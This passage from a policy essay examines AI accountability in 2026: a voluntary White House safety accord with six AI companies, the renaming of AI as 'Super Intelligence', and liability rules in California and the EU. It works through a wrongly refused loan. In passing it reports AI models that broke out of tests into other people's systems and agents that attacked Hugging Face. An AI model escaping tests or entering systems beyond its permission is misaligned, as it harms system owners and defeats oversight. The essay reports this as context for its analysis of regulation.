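On 29 September 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into other people's systems, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

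1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone else and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino does not mention discrimination, wrongly refused benefits or dangerous advice to teenagers. Hanna and Bender called the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 toothless, but those had at least included research on bias and privacy.

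The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. In Bovens's terms, the board committee is a kind of forum because it can question managers and perhaps dismiss them, but it belongs to the company it judges. No outside body can demand the auditor's findings or punish a company that ignores them. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to appoint their auditors by the end of the month, so the promises may have some effect. The text also says that governments might one day turn the measures into law.

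The Accord only partly supports the authority claim. Companies have gained a large say in the rules that bind them, and the rules are soft, but the link to the warnings is missing. The administration seems to have offered self-regulation because it disliked regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Dario Amodei, the most prominent pessimist involved, called the pact only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

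When alarm did affect this administration, it pushed towards more control. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that a White House committed to freeing AI from government was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, because some of them could find security flaws very quickly. The restrictions on Claude Fable 5 came the next month. These measures didn't address wrongly stopped benefits, but they did little to help the developers either.

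### All AI becomes "Super Intelligence"

On the day he signed the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the order, which mentions "limitless opportunities", the new name better captures the technology's promise (Giella, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

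The order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean whatever federal law calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. That covers far more than the hypothetical system that researchers call superintelligence. It would include the imaginary benefits office's scoring program, if the office were an American federal agency, and the program that flagged contracts for ceiling lifts at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

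The name is hype, since it implies that every system has an ability that most of them plainly lack. The hype is odd because it advertises products with a word that people use to warn of catastrophe, though Vinsel might have predicted that the same word could be used for both.

The renaming could affect accountability, because a claimant who reads that Super Intelligence has reviewed her file may be less inclined to appeal than one who reads that a scoring program did. The consent claim predicts this effect, and an experiment could easily test it. The name also confuses the debate about future AI. The week Giella was writing, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress to ban superintelligence, a term that, as the administration uses it, would include the software that sorts an agency's mail. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would keep the term for models that came close to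 deserving it, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

So far the order has had little legal effect. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that it leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts as they are, but tells the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most advanced systems, a crude program that stops people's payments might fall outside laws written for AI. If Congress keeps the present definition, little will change except the name. Even the renaming is incomplete, because Giella found federal web pages that used both names.

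### A world without the warnings

None of this evidence can establish how much attention present harms would have had without the warnings. Suppose a committee held four hearings on present harms in 2022, then six on present harms and five on catastrophe in 2024. Hearings on present harms rose by two. But without the warnings, ChatGPT might have prompted the committee to hold nine, in which case the warnings displaced three. Or the warnings might have made AI a respectable subject, and without them the committee would have stayed at four, in which case they added two.

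Comparing the periods before and after the warnings cannot show whether they drew law and money away from present harms, because other things changed at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the pause letter, and the model frightened people about the future, gave companies new products to sell and gave journalists new harms to report. It would be better to compare places where people had heard the warnings with places where they had not. The state committees might have allowed this, but none of the 18 reports discussed AI with goals of its own, so the committees cannot be compared in this way.

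A field experiment could test whether warnings of catastrophe distract legislators from present harms. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen members of New Mexico's legislature the results of a survey of their own constituents about a spending bill, then compared how members voted. Researchers could similarly choose half the members of several legislatures at random and offer them a briefing on catastrophic risk, while offering the other half a briefing of the same length on an unrelated subject. Over the next two years they would count each member's bills, written questions and requests for hearings on present harms, such as wrongly stopped benefits. The distraction claim would gain support if members offered the catastrophe briefing did less about these harms than the others, and Grunewald's side would gain support if they did more.

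The programmes that place advisers in congressional offices could provide another test. When more offices ask for an adviser than a programme can supply, it could choose among them by lot. Researchers could then compare the offices that received one with those that didn't, which would also test the complaint about philanthropic influence.

Both designs have problems. Legislators talk to one another, so the unbriefed half would hear some of the warnings second-hand. Nearly all legislators have also heard the warnings already, so the experiment would measure the effect of hearing more about catastrophe, not of hearing about it for the first time. It would also reveal little about party leaders, who control much of the timetable and are too few to randomise. The best evidence about them would be documents, such as a draft agenda with a hearing on benefits crossed out and a note explaining why.

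## Which legal rules keep responsibility with developers and deployers?

People harmed by an AI system can sue without waiting for a legislature to take up the issue. Judges will mostly apply rules much older than AI.

### Rules made for other tools

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, a briefing for members voting on a bill, a plaintiff in California has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage. The court looks at how carefully someone built, chose or supervised the tool, however sophisticated it was. Most of the evidence about this is in the defendant's files, which makes it difficult for the plaintiff to prove.

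Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. The plaintiff must show a defect, such as a bad design or a missing warning. In *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a lawsuit over the death of Alice Carrier, the plaintiff alleges both defects under strict liability and again as negligence. Pleading both theories is sensible because American courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product".

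An employer also has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in their work, even if it hired and trained them well. The law does not treat a program as an employee, so this rule does not cover a program's mistakes. A bank is liable if its clerk carelessly misreads an application, but if a program misreads it, the customer may have to show that somebody was careless in buying or checking the program. Courts can sometimes avoid the problem, as the tribunal in Moffatt's case did by treating Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website.

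### A chain of suppliers

Finding the careless person is harder when several companies built the tool. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines AI supply chains, in which one company may rent out computing power, others provide the data and the underlying model, another adapts the model, and another sells the result to the public. A developer that updates its model may introduce an error into another company's product, and the seller may not know about the change or be able to reverse it. When a customer complains, the seller can blame the update, and the developer can blame how the seller used the model. Hopkins and colleagues call this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which support lines pass the customer back and forth.

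These rules distinguish between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. A different company may have to do each. For example, a lender can reverse its decision to refuse a loan, but only the developer may be able to repair the model that recommended the refusal.

Contracts make this worse. Few companies can build the largest models, and customers find it expensive to switch, so developers can insist on terms that disclaim responsibility. Hopkins and colleagues argue that people designed these arrangements and could design them differently. Their analysis uses simplified models of markets and doesn't measure how often injured people fail to find anyone to sue, so the size of the problem is unknown.

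### California bars one excuse

California's AB 316 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from shifting blame to the AI by arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Governor Newsom signed the law on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had escaped liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, so legislators were acting in advance. Its example of an attempt came from a news report that wrongly said Air Canada had argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

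TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared it would bar any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it still allowed. Under the final text, defendants can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether somebody else was at fault.

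These exceptions leave the law quite narrow. A lender cannot argue that its model acted alone, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, and a jury may see little difference between the two arguments. The lender and the developer can also blame each other. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy supported the bill but acknowledged that it did not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove.

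No court appears to have ruled on AB 316 yet. The California Attorney General's suit, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, relies on unfair competition and nuisance law. OpenAI could argue that AB 316 does not apply there because the law concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not the state.

The committee's analysis is also some evidence against the distraction claim. To explain why California needed a law about ordinary lawsuits, it cites the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 statement by AI researchers and others warning that AI's risks might be "catastrophic or existential". The passage helped justify a rule about harms that have already happened, though it may be standard background that staff reuse for many AI bills.

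### What European deployers will have to do

The EU AI Act gives deployers duties that apply whether or not anyone sues them. These duties cover "high-risk" uses, which include assessing creditworthiness, sorting job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell both the developer and the authorities. They must also tell people when they use the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

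If the imaginary benefits office were in the EU, these duties would address much of what went wrong there. An official with real authority would have to oversee the scoring program, and an investigator could ask for the logs.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirmed the Commission's proposal to postpone them, and set the date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above.

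Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a system's design was already on the market before the new date, the Act will generally cover it only once the design changes significantly. This exception also covers new copies of the old design, so a lender could buy one in 2029 and have none of these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has changed.

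### Paying for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and explicitly covers software, including AI. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that reach the market from that date. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by mid-August, while twelve other countries had drafts and five had made no known progress. People injured in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

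The directive should make it easier to prove a case against the maker of a complicated system. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence in a form that people can understand. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, the court can presume that point if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

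Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect when they released the product, a defence that recalls Matthias's responsibility gap. Germany is keeping this defence, except for genetic engineering, while Finland will continue to exclude it. A developer that has publicly warned about a particular kind of dangerous behaviour may find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered it. A general warning about human extinction would be much less useful to a claimant who had received bad medical advice.

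### Who pays for a wrongly refused loan?

Suppose a woman in Germany with three part-time jobs applies for a loan of €15,000 to buy a car. The lender uses a credit model bought from a software company. After an update, the model counts only one of her three wages, and the lender rejects her. She borrows elsewhere at 14 per cent interest instead of 8, which costs her nearly €2,700 more over five years.

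The lender has to explain the decision, even though another company built the model. If the decision was fully automated, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives the applicant a right to meaningful information about how the lender reached it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. In 2025 the court added that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, so handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

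The AI Act contains another right to an explanation, described in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. It covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, so it could help her if an employee had made the final decision after looking at the score. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that it applies only where the GDPR's right does not. The July regulation did not postpone this article but postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so she may not be able to use the right before December 2027.

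BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. In this case an explanation might be enough to get the loan approved, because the applicant could point out the two missing wages. But the lender may have to ask the software company what went wrong, and their contract may not require the company to help.

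It is much less clear whether anyone has to pay her €2,700. The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Its preamble excludes claims for purely financial loss or discrimination, so she could not use the directive to recover the extra interest from the software company, even if its model was defective.

The loan applicant could seek compensation from the lender under the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. She would have to prove that the lender broke the law, that she lost money and that the breach caused the loss. If the lender would have refused her even after counting all three wages, she would probably get nothing for the extra interest. Since most part-time workers are women, she might also allege indirect sex discrimination. If she showed facts that suggested it, EU law would require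 the lender to disprove it.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped her by making it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault in claims that product liability does not cover. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Her position in California would be similar. Federal law entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, but to recover the money by suing for negligence, she would have to prove every element of her case. Courts are also often reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. AB 316 would only stop the lender from arguing that the model caused the harm autonomously.

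### Rules for uses or rules for models?

Supporters of rules tied to uses argue that harm depends on what an organisation does with AI. The same model may be harmless when it writes birthday cards but can do serious damage when a lender uses it to assess applicants. Such rules apply to the deployer, which knows its customers and decides whether a person checks the result. They also cover crude systems such as Robodebt, which relied on dividing annual income by 26 and would have fallen outside a law that applied only to powerful models.

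Others want rules tied to powerful models, because developers can make a model safer before anyone deploys it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who argues that if legislators wait for the most advanced systems to do concrete harm, they will almost certainly act too late. The break-in at Hugging Face supports his argument, since it happened during a test and a law about lending or hiring would not have applied. Rules for models can also help with present harms. Hopkins and colleagues warn that when many companies build on the same few models, one flaw can reappear in all their products.

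Each approach has a different weakness. A list of high-risk uses may omit a use that emerges next year, and an AI agent that can do almost any office job is hard to place on such a list. A threshold of computing power may become outdated as developers learn to build stronger models with less. The EU has adopted both approaches. It began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, well before the duties on high-risk uses start (Reed Smith, 2026).

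Incident-reporting duties can serve both people concerned about AI's present harms and people concerned about its future risks. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. It requires the same of developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, as does California's SB 53. If regulators shared what they learned from lenders' and laboratories' reports, each group might be warned about strange agent behaviour seen by the other.

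Audits could also help address both current harms and future risks. AB 1018, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed outside audits of systems that make important decisions about people, and would have made developers share their performance tests with deployers. An auditor with access to a model and its old versions could check whether it miscounts wages, and a specialist could use the same access to check whether it tries to escape from tests.

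Whistleblower protection is useful for similar reasons, but laws differ in whom they protect. The EU's general law on whistleblowers covers people who report any breach of the AI Act. SB 53 mainly protects employees who work on catastrophic risks, so an engineer who discovered that a credit model was rejecting part-time workers would probably need to rely on another law.

### Who should carry the risk?

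Strict liability may discourage companies from releasing useful systems. Suppose a diagnostic program finds 100 tumours that doctors would have missed, but misses ten that they would have found. If its developer had to pay for the ten and earned nothing extra for the 100, the developer might withdraw a program that does far more good than harm. Product liability is less severe, because a missed tumour does not by itself prove that the program was defective. The developer can also buy insurance and raise the program's price so that the hospitals that benefit share the cost, but poor hospitals may then be unable to afford it.

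One compromise is to protect developers that accept outside checks. SB 813, another California bill from 2025, proposed that courts presume a developer was not liable for harm caused by its AI system if a private body approved by the state's attorney general had certified the system. A plaintiff could try to overturn the presumption. This might encourage careful testing, but it would also give the private body great influence over whether injured people were compensated. If the industry came to dominate that body, the result would be a good example of the critics' claim about authority.

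Small deployers complain instead that they have little control over the models they use. A local lender cannot inspect a large developer's training data, refuse its standard contract or prevent a bad update. Dan Davies's principle that people are accountable only for what they can change suggests that the developer should bear the cost of a flaw in the model. But the lender chose to buy the model, and could have let an employee check the applicant's wages before refusing her.

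The Product Liability Directive makes companies jointly liable when more than one of them is responsible for the same damage. The injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. That helps the claimant, but a small company that pays the full amount may find it hard to recover a large supplier's share.

The AI Act is also meant to give smaller companies the information they need. If a company turns somebody else's general-purpose system into a high-risk one, for example by using it to score loan applicants, the Act treats that company as the new developer. The original developer must then provide technical documents, describe known failures and allow access for testing, and can be fined under the July regulation if it does not. But these duties do not apply if the original developer has clearly specified that customers must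 not turn its system into a high-risk one.
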